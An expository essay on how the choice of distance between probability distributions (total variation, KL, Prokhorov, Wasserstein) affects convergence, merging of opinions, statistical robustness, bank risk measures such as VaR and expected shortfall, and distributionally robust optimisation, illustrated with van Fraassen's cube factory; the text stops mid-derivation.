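Invariance doesn't settle which distance to use. Gibbs and Su give an example with ten outcomes. One belief gives probability 0.6 to one outcome and 0.1 to each of four others, and a second gives 0.2 to each of the same five. Both are at total variation distance 0.5 from the uniform distribution, but their KL divergences from it are 1.075 and 0.693. A small KL divergence guarantees a small total variation distance, by *Pinsker's inequality*, TV² ≤ KL/2. *Algorithmic randomness and the weak merging of computable probability measures* (Huttegger, Walsh and Zaffora Blando, 2025) uses this inequality to compare ways of measuring agreement. But a small total variation distance doesn't guarantee a small KL divergence. If P gives probability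 0.001 to an event that Q rules out, and the two otherwise agree as closely as possible, their total variation distance is 0.001 and KL(P‖Q) is infinite.

For quantities on a line, the *Kolmogorov metric* is the largest difference, over all x, between the probabilities that P and Q give to "the edge is at most x". It uses only the order of the outcomes, so any increasing relabelling preserves it, including the change from edge to volume. But it still puts certainty that the edge is 1.9 cm at distance 1 from certainty that it is 2.0 cm.

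### The weak topology

If successive agents are certain that the edge is 0.9 cm, 0.99 cm, 0.999 cm and so on, their expectations of a continuous function f are f(0.9), f(0.99), f(0.999) and so on, which approach f(1). Their beliefs therefore converge in the weak topology to certainty that the edge is 1 cm. In total variation, each belief is at distance 1 from that certainty, because it gives no probability to an edge of exactly 1 cm.

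The weak topology depends only on which functions on the outcome space are continuous. The same functions are continuous whether cubes are described by edge or by volume, so the same sequences of beliefs converge weakly under both descriptions. Relabellings that are continuous in both directions never affect weak convergence, but others can. If someone swaps the labels of the 1 cm and 0.5 cm cubes and treats the new labels as ordinary numbers, the sequence 0.9, 0.99, 0.999 and so on converges to the label 1, which now belongs to the 0.5 cm cube. The swap leaves every total variation distance unchanged.

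A topology doesn't define numerical distances, so an agent can't use the weak topology to tell whether two beliefs are within 0.1 of each other.

### Distances built from a ground metric

The *Prokhorov metric* supplies such numbers. For an event B, let B^ε be the set of outcomes within ε of some outcome in B. The Prokhorov distance between P and Q is the smallest ε (strictly, the lower limit of the values) for which

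P(B) ≤ Q(B^ε) + ε for every event B

Equivalently, we can draw one cube from each belief and correlate the draws to make the cubes as similar as possible. The distance is below ε if the cubes can be made to differ by more than ε with probability less than ε. Two beliefs are therefore close if most of the probability needs to move only a short way to turn one into the other, however far the small remainder has to move.

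In the Prokhorov metric, the number ε serves as both a distance between outcomes and a probability, so the unit of measurement matters. Certainty that a cube's edge is 1.9 cm and certainty that it is 2.0 cm are 0.1 apart when the ground metric uses edge length in centimetres. They are 1 apart, the largest possible value, when it uses edge length in millimetres or volume in cubic centimetres.

These changes don't affect which sequences of beliefs converge. Gibbs and Su note that on any separable metric space (one with a countable set of points that comes arbitrarily close to every point), beliefs converge in the Prokhorov metric exactly when they converge weakly. Weak convergence depends only on the topology, which edge and volume share, so the same sequences converge under both even though the Prokhorov distances differ.

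*Wasserstein distance* measures the cost of turning one belief into another. A *transport plan* π specifies how much probability to move from each outcome x to each outcome y so that P becomes Q. For an order p of at least 1, the distance is

W_p(P, Q) = (inf_π ∫ d(x, y)^p dπ(x, y))^(1/p)

where d is the ground metric and the infimum is over all transport plans. As Chaouach, Oomen and Boskos (2025), in *Tractable Reformulations of DRO Problems over Structured Optimal Transport Ambiguity Sets*, point out, higher orders give more weight to long moves. Order 1 is also called the Kantorovich–Rubinstein distance.

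The Wasserstein distance between two certainties is the ground distance between their outcomes, so which of two certainties is closer to a third can depend on whether we measure by edge or by volume, as it does for cubes. The two flat beliefs have a total variation distance of 0.385 in either description, but their order-1 Wasserstein distance is 0.5 cm by edge and 2 cm³ by volume. The rounded belief is at the maximum total variation distance from the belief that is flat over edge length, but its order-1 Wasserstein distance from that belief is only 0.005 cm by edge.

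The order-1 distance between two beliefs equals the largest possible difference in expected payoff, among payoffs that change by at most 1 per unit of ground distance. Choosing a ground metric therefore means choosing which payoffs count as changing gradually. For the iron buyer, whose payoff is the volume of the cube, a volume distance of 0.1 cm³ limits the difference in expected iron to 0.1 cm³. An edge distance of 0.1 cm limits it only to 1.2 cm³, because volume can change by up to 12 cm³ per centimetre of edge in van Fraassen's factory.

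Gibbs and Su prove bounds that connect the two metric-based distances. If no two outcomes are more than D apart, then

Prokhorov² ≤ W₁ ≤ (D + 1)·Prokhorov

If the largest distance D between any two points in the space is finite, the order-1 distance shrinks to zero exactly when the Prokhorov distance does. In van Fraassen's factory, D is finite whether cubes are measured by edge (2 cm) or by volume (8 cm³), so the choice between the order-1 and Prokhorov distances affects how far apart two beliefs are but not which sequences of beliefs converge.

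### Cubes of unlimited size

The upper bound fails when D is infinite, and the choice of ground metric can then affect convergence too. A standard theorem identifies what Wasserstein convergence requires beyond weak convergence. The *p-th moment* of a belief P is the expected value of d(x, x₀)^p, where x₀ is a fixed reference outcome. For beliefs with finite p-th moments on a complete separable metric space, W_p(P_n, P) tends to 0 if and only if

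1. P_n converges weakly to P, and
2. the p-th moments of P_n converge to the p-th moment of P.

If the moments converge for one reference outcome and the beliefs converge weakly, the moments converge for every other reference outcome as well.

Part of the theorem follows from a fact that Yue, Kuhn and Wiesemann (2020) use in a proof in *On Linear Optimization over Wasserstein Balls*. A belief's Wasserstein distance from certainty of x₀ is the p-th root of its p-th moment about x₀, because all its probability has to move to x₀. If P_n converges to P in Wasserstein distance, then by the triangle inequality its distance from certainty of x₀ converges to P's, and so does its p-th moment. P_n also converges weakly to P, by the lower bound above, which doesn't need a finite D. Conversely, if P_n converges weakly to P, we can pair draws from P_n with draws from P so that they are usually close.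 If the p-th moments also converge, the rare distant pairs add almost nothing to the Wasserstein distance.

Suppose the factory drops its 2 cm limit and can make cubes of any size. The n-th belief gives probability 1 − 1/n to an edge of 0 and probability 1/n to an edge of √n cm. To turn it into certainty of 0, one must move probability 1/n from √n to 0. The order-1 costs are

- by edge: (1/n)·√n = 1/√n
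- by volume: (1/n)·(√n)³ = √n

At n = 10,000, the belief gives a one-in-10,000 chance to a cube with an edge of a metre. The distance between this belief and certainty that the cube has size 0 is 0.01 cm under the edge metric and 100 cm³ under the volume metric. As n grows, the beliefs converge to that certainty under the edge metric and move further from it under the volume metric, even though the two metrics give the same topology on cube sizes. The volume metric reflects the buyer's position, since the expected amount of iron grows without limit.

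Changing the order can have the same effect as changing the metric. With the edge metric, the order-2 distance is 1 for every n, while the order-3 distance is n^(1/6), which grows without limit. By the moment theorem, the same sequences converge in the order-3 distance with the edge metric and in the order-1 distance with the volume metric, because the third moment of the edge is the first moment of the volume.

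| Distance or topology | What it needs from the outcome space | Do certainties of 0.9, 0.99, 0.999 … approach certainty of 1? | Do the beliefs with mass 1/n at √n approach certainty of 0? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total variation | events | no | yes |
| KL divergence | events | no | in one direction only |
| Kolmogorov | order | no | yes |
| Weak topology | topology | yes | yes |
| Prokhorov | ground metric | yes | yes |
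| Wasserstein, order 1 | ground metric | yes | by edge yes, by volume no |

Neither total variation nor Wasserstein distance is stricter in every case. The certainties that approach 1 cm converge in Wasserstein distance but not in total variation. The beliefs about unlimited cubes converge in total variation but not in Wasserstein distance under the volume metric. Convergence in any of these distances implies weak convergence. *Data-driven robust Markov decision processes on Borel spaces* (Ramani, 2026) uses this to cover total variation, KL, Prokhorov and Wasserstein with a single set of convergence proofs.

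### Agreement after shared evidence

Distances between beliefs also matter to a common defence of arbitrary priors, that agents who start with different priors will come to agree as they see the same evidence. Stewart and Nielsen explain that Bayesians use theorems about this *merging of opinions* to answer the complaint that priors are subjective, and they prove a version for sets of distributions.

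David Blackwell and Lester Dubins (1962) proved the best-known theorem. Let P and Q be two agents' beliefs about an endless sequence of observations. Suppose Q gives probability 0 to every event that P does, a condition called *absolute continuity* of Q with respect to P. Then, with probability 1 according to Q, the total variation distance between the agents' updated beliefs about the entire future tends to 0. As QuantEcon's *Merging of Opinions* notes, if the condition holds in both directions, each agent is certain that their beliefs will merge.

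Absolute continuity means Q has a density Z relative to P over whole sequences. After n observations, the density of the updated Q relative to the updated P is Z/Z_n, where Z_n is the expectation of Z under P given those observations. The whole sequence determines Z, so as n grows, Z_n approaches Z and the ratio approaches 1.

For example, one agent could hold Jeffreys's prior about a coin's bias and another a flat prior. After 3 heads in 10 tosses, they give the next head probabilities of 0.318 and 0.333. After 300 heads in 1,000, the probabilities are 0.3002 and 0.3004. The theorem is stronger than this example shows, because it covers every event in the infinite future. It also uses no metric, so its conclusion holds under any relabelling of the outcomes.

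However, absolute continuity is a strong condition, and *Merging and testing opinions* (2014) shows that merging in this sense essentially requires it. Suppose a third agent is certain that the coin's bias is exactly 0.3. This agent gives probability 1 to the long-run share of heads being 0.3, while the agent with the flat prior gives it probability 0. No finite number of tosses changes either probability, so the total variation distance between their beliefs about the whole future stays at 1. Yet if the bias is 0.3, their predictions for the next toss become nearly identical. Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer called agreement about the next observation *weak merging*, and Huttegger and colleagues study when it occurs.

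Diaconis and Freedman (1986), in *On the Consistency of Bayes Estimates*, also compare forecasts of the infinite future, but use the weak topology instead of total variation. They call a prior *consistent* if the updated belief converges weakly to certainty in the true parameter, whatever that parameter is. Under continuity conditions on the model, they prove that a prior is consistent exactly when every agent with a different prior is sure that its forecasts will merge weakly with those of the prior's holder. The flat prior over the coin's bias is consistent, so its forecasts merge weakly with those of the agent who is certain of 0.3. But when each observation has infinitely many possible outcomes, a prior can give positive probability to every weak neighbourhood of the truth and still lead its holder to a wrong answer.

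### Forecasts that never settle

Two agents' forecasts can also approach each other without approaching any fixed belief. Pachl (2010), in *Weak uniform structures on probability distributions*, explains that defining this kind of agreement takes a *uniform structure*, which contains more information than a topology but less than a metric. A topology determines when a moving point approaches a fixed one, but not when two moving points approach each other. Two metrics have the same uniform structure if, whenever the distance between two sequences shrinks to zero under either metric, it also does so under the other.

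D'Aristotile, Diaconis and Freedman compared three definitions of merging in 1988. Davydov and Rotar (2007), in *On Asymptotic Proximity of Distributions*, list them as follows, for forecasts P_n and Q_n:

1. The Prokhorov distance between P_n and Q_n tends to 0.
2. For every bounded continuous function on the outcomes, the difference between its expectations under P_n and Q_n tends to 0.
3. For every bounded function of the whole belief that is continuous in the weak topology, the difference between its values at P_n and Q_n tends to 0.

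The third condition implies the second, which implies the first. All three are equivalent only when the outcome space is compact, like the range from 0 to 2 cm.

The first two definitions can disagree. Suppose one forecaster is certain that the n-th cube in a series will have an edge of n cm, and another is certain that it will be n + 1/n cm. Measured by edge length, the Prokhorov distance between their beliefs is 1/n, which tends to 0, so they merge by the first definition. Let f be a bounded, continuous function that rises to a spike of height 1 at each whole number n ≥ 2 and falls to 0 by n ± 1/n. For every n ≥ 2, the expectation of f is 1 for the first forecaster and 0 for the second, so they don't merge by the second definition.

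The third definition can fail even when total variation tends to 0. Diaconis and Freedman compare a belief that gives the whole number n probability 1 with one that gives n probability 1 − 1/n and n + 1 probability 1/n. The total variation distance between them is 1/n, which tends to 0 as n grows. But the quantity P(1) + P(2)² + P(3)³ + …, where P(k) is the probability of k, is 1 for the first belief and tends to 1/e, about 0.37, for the second.

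Davydov and Rotar consider it unnatural for a definition to exclude forecasts as close as n and n + 1/n. They recommend requiring agreement only for *uniformly* continuous functions, which rules out functions with ever steeper spikes, and prove that this is equivalent to the first definition. Pachl reaches a similar conclusion from two general conditions on a reasonable uniform structure. One is that forecasts must count as merging whenever their draws can be paired so that the distance between paired draws shrinks to zero.

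This condition relies on the ground metric, and Davydov and Rotar acknowledge that n and n + 1/n may not be close under other metrics. By volume, the two forecasts differ by

(n + 1/n)³ − n³ = 3n + 3/n + 1/n³

The volumes differ by about 30 cm³ for the tenth cube and 3,000 cm³ for the thousandth, so the Prokhorov distance by volume is always 1, the maximum. The forecasters merge only when distance is measured by edge, although the two metrics share a topology.

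Another metric makes merging easier. A shipper might compare cubes by how many fit in a row one metre long, which is 100/x for an edge of x cm. This metric also has the same topology for cubes with positive edges. A forecaster who is certain of n cm now merges even with one who is certain of 2n cm, because 100/n and 100/(2n) both tend to 0, although the distance between the two forecasters measured by edge grows with every cube.

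In van Fraassen's original factory, measuring cubes by edge or by volume can't affect merging, because all metrics with the same topology on a compact space have the same uniform structure. The choice also can't affect merging when cube size is unlimited, provided at least one forecaster's beliefs are *tight*, meaning that for any small ε, a single bounded range of edges always contains all but ε of the probability. Davydov and Rotar show that merging then reduces to weak convergence, which depends only on the topology.

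## Robust estimators and risk measures

Statisticians also need a distance between distributions when they ask whether small errors in the data would greatly change an estimate. An estimate is itself random because it depends on the sample. In 1971 Frank Hampel defined robustness as a form of continuity, calling an estimate robust if a small change in the distribution of the data causes only a small change in the distribution of the estimate.

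The exact definition below follows *Note on Qualitative Robustness of Multivariate Sample Mean and Median* (Gordienko, Novikov and Ruiz de Chávez, 2013). Let T_n be an estimate from n independent observations, and write law_P(T_n) for its distribution when each observation comes from P. The estimate is *qualitatively robust* at P if for every ε > 0 there is a δ > 0 such that, for every distribution Q,

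π(P, Q) < δ implies π(law_P(T_n), law_Q(T_n)) < ε for all n

Here π is the Prokhorov metric. Two distributions are close under π if one can be turned into the other by moving most of the probability a short distance and a small remainder any distance. Zähle (2012), in *Qualitative robustness of statistical functionals under strong mixing*, credits Peter Huber with a version of the robustness condition that has to hold only for large enough samples.

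Many estimates apply a fixed rule T, such as "take the average", to the observed frequencies. In a large sample from P, the estimate is almost always near T(P), and in a large sample from Q it is almost always near T(Q). The two distributions of estimates are therefore close when T(P) and T(Q) are close. This is the idea behind Hampel's theorem, by which an estimate of this kind is robust at P if T is continuous there in the weak topology. The converse holds if the estimates converge to T(Q) for every Q near P. Edge and volume give the same weak topology, so switching between them doesn't change whether an estimate counts as robust under Hampel's theorem.

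### The mean and the median

Suppose a factory can make cubes of any size, and every cube so far has an edge of 1 cm. If we move 0.001 of the probability to an edge of 10,000 cm, the Prokhorov distance from the original distribution is only 0.001, but the mean edge rises from 1 cm to about 11 cm. Moving the same 0.001 further out raises the mean without limit and leaves the Prokhorov distance unchanged. However small a Prokhorov distance we allow, we can raise the mean as far as we like in this way, so the mean is not robust at any distribution. In van Fraassen's factory, where no edge exceeds 2 cm, moving 0.001 of the probability changes the mean by at most 0.002 cm, and the mean is robust.

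The median stays at 1 cm in this example. In general, if Q is within δ of P, the median of Q is at most δ above P's quantile at level 1/2 + δ and at most δ below P's quantile at level 1/2 − δ. If P is flat over edges from 0 to 2 cm and δ is 0.01, the median of Q is between 0.97 and 1.03 cm. As δ shrinks, these bounds converge to the median of P if that median is unique. If half the cubes have edges of 1 cm and half have edges of 2 cm, every number in between is a median, and a tiny shift of probability from one size to the other can move the median from 1 to 2 cm.

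The *breakdown point* measures an estimator's tolerance for error as the largest distance from P within which its large-sample estimates stay in some bounded range. *M-estimates and robust location estimates* (2003) gives a breakdown point of 0 for the mean and 1/2 for the median, using the Prokhorov metric.

These verdicts depend on the metric. Gordienko and colleagues show that replacing the Prokhorov metric in Hampel's definition with the order-1 Wasserstein distance makes the mean robust. This is because the Wasserstein distance between the distributions of two sample means is never larger than that between the distributions of single observations. The move to 10,000 cm no longer counts as small, because it shifts observations by about 10 cm on average.

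With a Wasserstein distance, robustness also depends on the ground metric. An iron buyer might estimate the mean volume of cubes whose size has no upper limit. This estimate is robust if the distance is based on volume, but not if it is based on edge length, because beliefs can converge in the edge-length distance while their mean volume grows without limit.

Gordienko and colleagues also construct a pair of metrics under which the mean is robust and the median is not, the reverse of Hampel's result. They compare a normal distribution with an almost identical one that has a narrow dip in its density at the centre. Few observations fall in the dip, so in very large samples the median is much less precise than it would be under the normal distribution. Their criterion multiplies differences between estimates by √n, so this loss of precision counts against the median. They say they did not choose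 these metrics for any advantage in statistical practice, but the example shows that even the median's robustness depends on the choice of metrics.

### Value-at-risk and expected shortfall

The choice of metric became a practical dispute in finance, where banks summarise the distribution of a portfolio's possible losses with a single number. *Value-at-risk* (VaR) at the 99% level is the 99% quantile of the loss, so the probability of losing more than this is at most 1%. *Expected shortfall* (ES) at the same level is the average loss in the worst 1% of cases.

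*Robustness and sensitivity analysis of risk measurement procedures* (Cont, Deguest and Scandolo, 2010) compared VaR and ES on 1,000 loss scenarios for a portfolio of derivatives. VaR was $8.887 million and ES was $9.291 million. Adding one loss of $20 million to the data would raise ES by about 12%, and a larger loss would raise it further. VaR is the eleventh-largest loss in the data, so one extra loss of any size can raise it only to the original tenth-largest. Pushing VaR arbitrarily high would take eleven corrupted entries.

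Many academics nevertheless prefer ES because it is *coherent*. Coherence mainly requires subadditivity, which means that the risk of two positions together is never more than the sum of their separate risks. VaR can violate subadditivity. Suppose each of two independent loans loses $100 million with probability 0.8%. Each has a 99% VaR of 0, but the chance that at least one defaults is about 1.6%, so together they have a VaR of $100 million. The 99% ES is $80 million for each loan and about $101 million for the pair.

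Cont and colleagues prove that this kind of coherence conflicts with Hampel's robustness for risk measures that average the quantiles of the loss with fixed weights. VaR puts all the weight on one quantile, and ES spreads it evenly over the worst ones. Such a measure is subadditive only if the weight never falls as losses get worse, so the worst losses must carry some weight. But it is continuous in the weak topology only if it gives no weight to quantiles close enough to 0% or 100%, so no measure of this type can meet both conditions. ES estimated from past losses is therefore not robust at any distribution with a finite mean, while VaR is robust wherever its quantile is unique.

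VaR's advantage also depends on how the bank estimates VaR. If the bank fits a normal distribution to its losses and calculates VaR from that fit, the effect of one extra loss grows with the square of its size, so the estimate is no longer robust.

Cont and colleagues point out that leaving out a small fraction of the most extreme losses makes ES robust. But whether an estimator is classed as robust may be a poor guide to how it behaves in a sample of realistic size. With 1,000 losses, leaving out the worst 0.001% of the distribution reduces the weight on the largest loss only from 10% to 9.9%, so a $20 million loss would move the "robust" estimate almost as much as the "non-robust" one. The two are classed differently because Hampel's definition allows the sample size to grow without limit.

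### Topologies that control the tails

Krätschmer, Schied and Zähle (2012), in *Comparative and qualitative robustness for law-invariant risk measures*, accept the theorem but argue that the weak topology is the wrong one for risk. In that topology, distributions with bounded losses can be arbitrarily close to any loss distribution, however heavy its tail. A risk measure that is continuous in the weak topology must therefore be nearly insensitive to the tail, which includes the large losses that occur in financial crises.

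They use finer topologies instead, in which fewer sequences of distributions converge. Choose a function ψ that says how heavily to count large losses, such as ψ(x) = |x|. Distributions converge in the *ψ-weak topology* if the expectation of every continuous function that grows no faster than ψ converges. The following metric generates it:

d_ψ(P, Q) = π(P, Q) + |∫ψ dP − ∫ψ dQ|

With ψ(x) = |x|, shifting 0.001 of the probability from 1 to 10,000 moves the distribution a distance of about 10 instead of 0.001. If ψ(x) = |x|^p with p ≥ 1, the order-p Wasserstein distance gives the same topology.

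Krätschmer and colleagues then replace the yes-or-no verdict with a degree of robustness, defined as 1/p, where p is the smallest power (strictly, the lower limit of the powers) for which a measure is robust in this sense. ES and the expected loss both have degree 1, the highest possible for a *convex* risk measure, including any coherent one, that depends only on the loss distribution. A measure that adds a penalty for the typical size of worse-than-average outcomes, computed from their squares, has degree 1/2. Measures that pass Hampel's original test have an infinite degree. On this scale, a bank that switches from VaR to ES loses some robustness but not all of it.

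The degree of robustness is more informative than a yes-or-no answer, but it depends on the coordinate. The mean volume of a cube has degree 1 if the data are volumes, but degree 1/3 if the data are edge lengths, because volume is the third power of edge length.

The ψ-weak results also hold only within sets of distributions for which the part of the expectation of ψ that comes from extreme values shrinks to zero at a common rate. On such sets the finer topology may coincide with the weak topology. *Domains of weak continuity of statistical functionals* (2015) studies sets where the two coincide. An estimate can be robust on these sets even if it is not robust in general. For example, suppose we know that the expected squared edge of a cube is at most 100 cm². Then a probability of 0.0001 can be placed on an edge of at most 1,000 cm, which adds at most 0.1 cm to the mean. This maximum effect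 shrinks to zero as the probability does.

This makes the two sides' theorems easier to reconcile. Cont and colleagues also define robustness relative to a set of plausible loss distributions, and acknowledge that requiring robustness to every perturbation would exclude the sample mean. Their result that ES is not robust allows every distribution with a finite mean. If a bank could justify a common limit on the tails, ES would be robust by their definition too. But 1,000 past losses provide very little evidence about an event with a probability of one in 100,000, so the limit has to come mainly from outside the data.

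*Quantitative Statistical Robustness in Distributionally Robust Optimization Models* (Xu and Zhang, 2021) gives a numerical version for the order-1 distance. If moving the data points by an average distance a changes an estimate by at most L·a, then the distributions of the estimate are at most L times as far apart as the distributions of the data, whatever the sample size. The constant L is 1 for the mean and 100 for ES at the 99% level. The median has no such constant, because moving one observation across a gap in the middle of the sample can shift the median by the full width of the gap. VaR has the same problem at its own quantile.

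### What regulators chose

Regulators use these measures to set how much capital banks and insurers must hold. Wang's *Robustness issues on risk measures* lists VaR for the European Union's Solvency II rules for insurers, ES for the Swiss Solvency Test, and both for the international Basel rules for banks.

The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which writes the bank rules, proposed moving from VaR to ES for market risk, mainly to capture losses in the tail. Its consultation, as quoted in Wang's *Robustness of risk measures in aggregation*, asked about "challenges in delivering robust backtesting". Backtesting, which means checking a bank's forecasts against its later losses, is easier for VaR than for ES. This differs from Hampel's robustness, which is about how an estimate responds to changes in the data. Hampel's robustness featured in the academic debate but doesn't seem to have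 decided the matter for the Committee, since ES fails his test.

### Risk under Wasserstein uncertainty

More recent work asks how bad a risk measure could get if the true loss distribution lies within a Wasserstein distance ε of the estimated one, P. Liu, Wang and Wang (2026), in *Robust distortion riskmetrics under Wasserstein ambiguity*, solve this problem for a broad class of measures, including many that are not convex. For ES at level α and a distance of order p, the worst case has a simple formula:

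worst-case ES = ES(P) + ε·(1 − α)^(−1/p)

At the 99% level, the increase is 100ε for order 1 and 10ε for order 2, whatever P is. A Prokhorov ball would have no finite worst case, because a small amount of probability could move to an arbitrarily large loss.

For VaR, the worst case raises the mildest of the worst 1% of losses to a common level v. The size of v follows from the budget:

∫ max(v − q(u), 0)^p du = ε^p, with u running from α to 1

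where q(u) is the u-quantile of the estimated loss. Suppose the loss is equally likely to be anything from $0 to $100 million, which gives a VaR of $99 million and an ES of $99.5 million. With an order-1 distance of only $200, the worst-case VaR is $200,000 higher, while the worst-case ES is $20,000 higher. VaR reacts more because a small budget is enough to lift the few losses just above the quantile.

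In this example, worst-case VaR and worst-case ES are the same when the distance is $5,000 or more. Liu and colleagues prove that for orders above 1 they are the same only if all losses beyond the quantile are equal in the estimated distribution. Otherwise, using ES in place of VaR in a worst-case calculation overstates the risk.

### Which errors count as small

VaR can also change greatly because of errors that are small by both standards. Suppose a bank thinks that a $100 million loan has a 0.99% chance of defaulting, when the true figure is 1.01%. The two loss distributions are 0.0002 apart in total variation and $20,000 apart in order-1 Wasserstein distance. Correcting the error raises the ES from $99 million to $100 million, but raises the VaR from 0 to $100 million. VaR is qualitatively robust at the bank's estimate of 0.99%, since the quantile there is unique, but only against changes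 in the default probability of less than 0.01 percentage points.

A bank may create this kind of problem by choosing its portfolio to minimise a risk measure. According to *Robustness in the Optimization of Risk Measures*, in many simple problems the choices that optimise VaR are generally not robust, while those that optimise ES generally are. One plausible reason is that minimising VaR rewards positions whose large losses lie just beyond the quantile. VaR leaves these losses out, but a slight error in their probability can mean that it should have included them.

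Cont and colleagues and Krätschmer and colleagues both prove correct results, but they disagree about whether a rare, enormous loss is a small change to the data. Consider a bank whose records show a loss of $900 million. If a clerk typed two extra zeros, the bank wants an estimate that barely moves, and the Prokhorov metric suits that purpose. If the loss is real, the bank most needs the estimate to reflect it, so a metric that counts the size of the loss is more suitable. The record looks the same in both cases, so the bank has to choose a metric based on what it knows about how its records go wrong.

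## Worst-case decisions over a ball of distributions

A bank that has chosen a metric for errors in its records can work out how bad its risk might be, but it still has to decide which positions to hold. *Distributionally robust optimization* is a general method for such decisions. The agent specifies an ambiguity set, which contains the distributions against which its decision has to perform well, and chooses the action a that minimises

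sup E_Q[f(a, x)], over all distributions Q in the set

where f(a, x) is the loss from action a when the outcome is x. In other words, the agent picks the action whose worst expected loss is smallest.

Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn (2017), in *Data-driven distributionally robust optimization using the Wasserstein metric*, trace the method to Herbert Scarf's 1958 analysis of how much stock a newsvendor should order. Scarf's set contained every distribution of demand with a given mean and variance. Gao and Kleywegt (2016), in *Distributionally Robust Stochastic Optimization with Wasserstein Distance*, object that the worst-case distribution in such a set has only two levels of demand, and that an order chosen for it does badly under more likely distributions.

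Another approach is to use a ball as the ambiguity set, containing every distribution within a chosen distance of an estimated one. An agent that trusts the estimate alone tends to do worse than it expects, because the action that looks best is often one whose loss the estimate understates. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn call this the optimizer's curse. A ball offers some protection, but the kind of protection depends on which distance measure is used.

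### Two balls around the same cube

Suppose our estimate is that the next cube from van Fraassen's factory is certain to have an edge of 1 cm. An order-1 Wasserstein ball of radius 0.5 cm under the edge metric contains every belief under which the edge differs from 1 cm by at most 0.5 cm on average. For a fair comparison with the volume metric, we can choose a radius that matches for small changes in the edge. Near 1 cm, changing the edge by a small amount ε cm changes the volume by about 3ε cm³, so the matching radius is 1.5 cm³.

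| Ball around certainty of a 1 cm edge | Possible mean edge (cm) | Possible mean volume (cm³) |
|---|---|---|
| Wasserstein, order 1, edge metric, radius 0.5 | 0.5 to 1.5 | 0.125 to 4.5 |
| Wasserstein, order 1, volume metric, radius 1.5 | 0 to 1.36 | 0 to 2.5 |
| Prokhorov, edge metric, radius 0.5 | 0.25 to 1.75 | 0.06 to 5.69 |
| KL, any finite radius | 1 | 1 |

The volume ball allows a mean edge of 0 because shrinking every cube to nothing removes 1 cm³, less than the 1.5 cm³ available. The largest mean edge it allows is 1.36 cm, the edge of a 2.5 cm³ cube. The edge ball allows a much larger mean volume than the volume ball does, because enlarging a cube's edge from 1 to 2 cm uses 1 cm of movement but adds 7 cm³. Moving half the probability this way uses the whole radius and gives a mean volume of 4.5 cm³.

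Which Wasserstein ball leads to more cautious choices depends on the decision. Suppose iron is worth $1 per cm³, and a buyer is offered the next cube for 10 cents. Under the edge ball, the cube's expected value is at least 12.5 cents, so the buyer accepts. Under the volume ball, its expected value could be zero, so the buyer declines. Now suppose a seller is offered $3 to promise delivery of the next cube. The worst-case expected cost is $2.50 under the volume ball, so the seller accepts, but $4.50 under the edge ball, so the seller refuses.

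The KL ball gives no protection because it contains only its centre. Every other distribution gives positive probability to an event that the centre rules out, so its divergence from the centre is infinite. If we measure the divergence in the opposite direction, a ball of radius δ lets up to 1 − e^(−δ) of the probability move anywhere. With δ = 0.1, that is 9.5%, whether it moves to 1.01 cm or to 2 cm. Gao and Kleywegt, who call this version Burg entropy, object that the permitted share does not depend on how extreme the destination is.

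They also prove a general formula for Wasserstein balls, which confirms the figure of 4.5 cm³. For a ball of order p and radius r around P, the worst expected loss is

min over λ ≥ 0 of { λ·r^p + E_P[ sup_y ( f(y) − λ·d(x, y)^p ) ] }

Here λ is a penalty for moving probability. For each outcome x, we find the destination y with the largest loss after subtracting the penalty for the move. In the cube example, a penalty of 7 per centimetre makes staying at 1 cm and moving to 2 cm equally good. The expectation is then 1, and the total is 7 × 0.5 + 1 = 4.5. The formula replaces a search over all distributions with a search over one number, λ. Gao and Kleywegt show that when the centre consists of N observations and a worst distribution exists, at least one worst distribution moves each observation to a single new place, except for one observation whose probability may split between two.

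### Unbounded losses

These worst cases are finite because no cube has an edge above 2 cm. If the factory can make cubes of any size, the worst case over some balls is infinite, so those balls are unusable.

As with the mean edge earlier, moving a small share of the probability far enough can raise the expectation of an unbounded loss without limit, and no neighbourhood in the weak topology prevents this. Every weak neighbourhood of P contains all beliefs whose expectations of some finite list of bounded continuous functions are close enough to P's. If no function on the list exceeds M in absolute value, moving a share t of the probability changes each expectation by at most 2tM, however far it moves, so the new belief stays in the neighbourhood when t is small enough. Every action with an unbounded loss therefore has an infinite worst case, and the method cannot rank such actions.

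Wasserstein balls limit how far probability can move on average. Yue and colleagues prove that if the centre has a finite p-th moment, the worst case over an order-p ball is finite exactly when the loss grows no faster than the p-th power of distance. Volume is the third power of the edge, so the worst-case expected volume over an order-1 edge ball is infinite. With a radius of 0.5 cm around certainty of 1 cm, a probability of 0.005 can move to a cube with an edge of 1 m, which adds about 5,000 cm³ to the mean. The worst-case expected volume is still finite over the volume ball of radius 1.5 cm³, where it is 2.5 cm³, and over an order-3 edge ball of radius 0.5 cm, where it is 1.5³, or about 3.4 cm³.

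A finite worst case is easier to work with if some distribution in the ball attains it, and compactness helps show that one does. A ball is *weakly compact* if every sequence of distributions in it has a subsequence that converges weakly to a distribution in the ball. Yue and colleagues prove that Wasserstein balls are weakly compact when the centre has a finite p-th moment and closed, bounded sets of outcomes are compact, as they are for edge lengths.

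1. The distributions in the ball have p-th moments below a common limit, so none of them can put much probability far away. Every sequence therefore has a weakly convergent subsequence.
2. The Wasserstein distance from the centre cannot jump upwards in a weak limit, so the limiting distribution is still within the radius.

Total variation and Prokhorov balls fail this test when cubes can be any size. Consider beliefs that give probability 0.9 to an edge of 1 cm and 0.1 to an edge of n cm. They are all within 0.1 of certainty that the edge is 1 cm, but as n grows they do not converge to any belief, because a tenth of the probability moves to ever larger edges. KL balls pass, because their members can put much probability only where the centre puts some. In van Fraassen's original factory, the possible edge lengths form a compact space, so all of these balls are weakly compact, as Ramani shows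 for all the usual distances on such a space.

Compactness guarantees that a worst distribution exists if the loss is continuous and grows more slowly than the p-th power of distance. A loss that grows at exactly that rate may have a finite worst case that no distribution attains. An example is the loss x²/(1 + x), whose slope increases towards 1, over an order-1 edge ball of radius 0.5 cm around certainty that the edge is 1 cm. Moving a smaller share of the probability proportionally farther always increases the expected loss, which approaches 1 but never reaches it.

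### Small balls

When the radius is small, simple formulas show what each ball treats as a threat. Lam (2013), in *Robust Sensitivity Analysis for Stochastic Systems*, developed the approximation for KL balls. The worst distribution multiplies the centre's density by a factor proportional to e^(βf), which shifts probability towards outcomes with high losses. For small β, this raises the expected loss by about β·Var(f) and uses up a divergence of about β²·Var(f)/2. If we set this divergence equal to the radius δ, we get β = √(2δ/Var(f)), and so

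worst case ≈ E[f] + √(2δ·Var(f))

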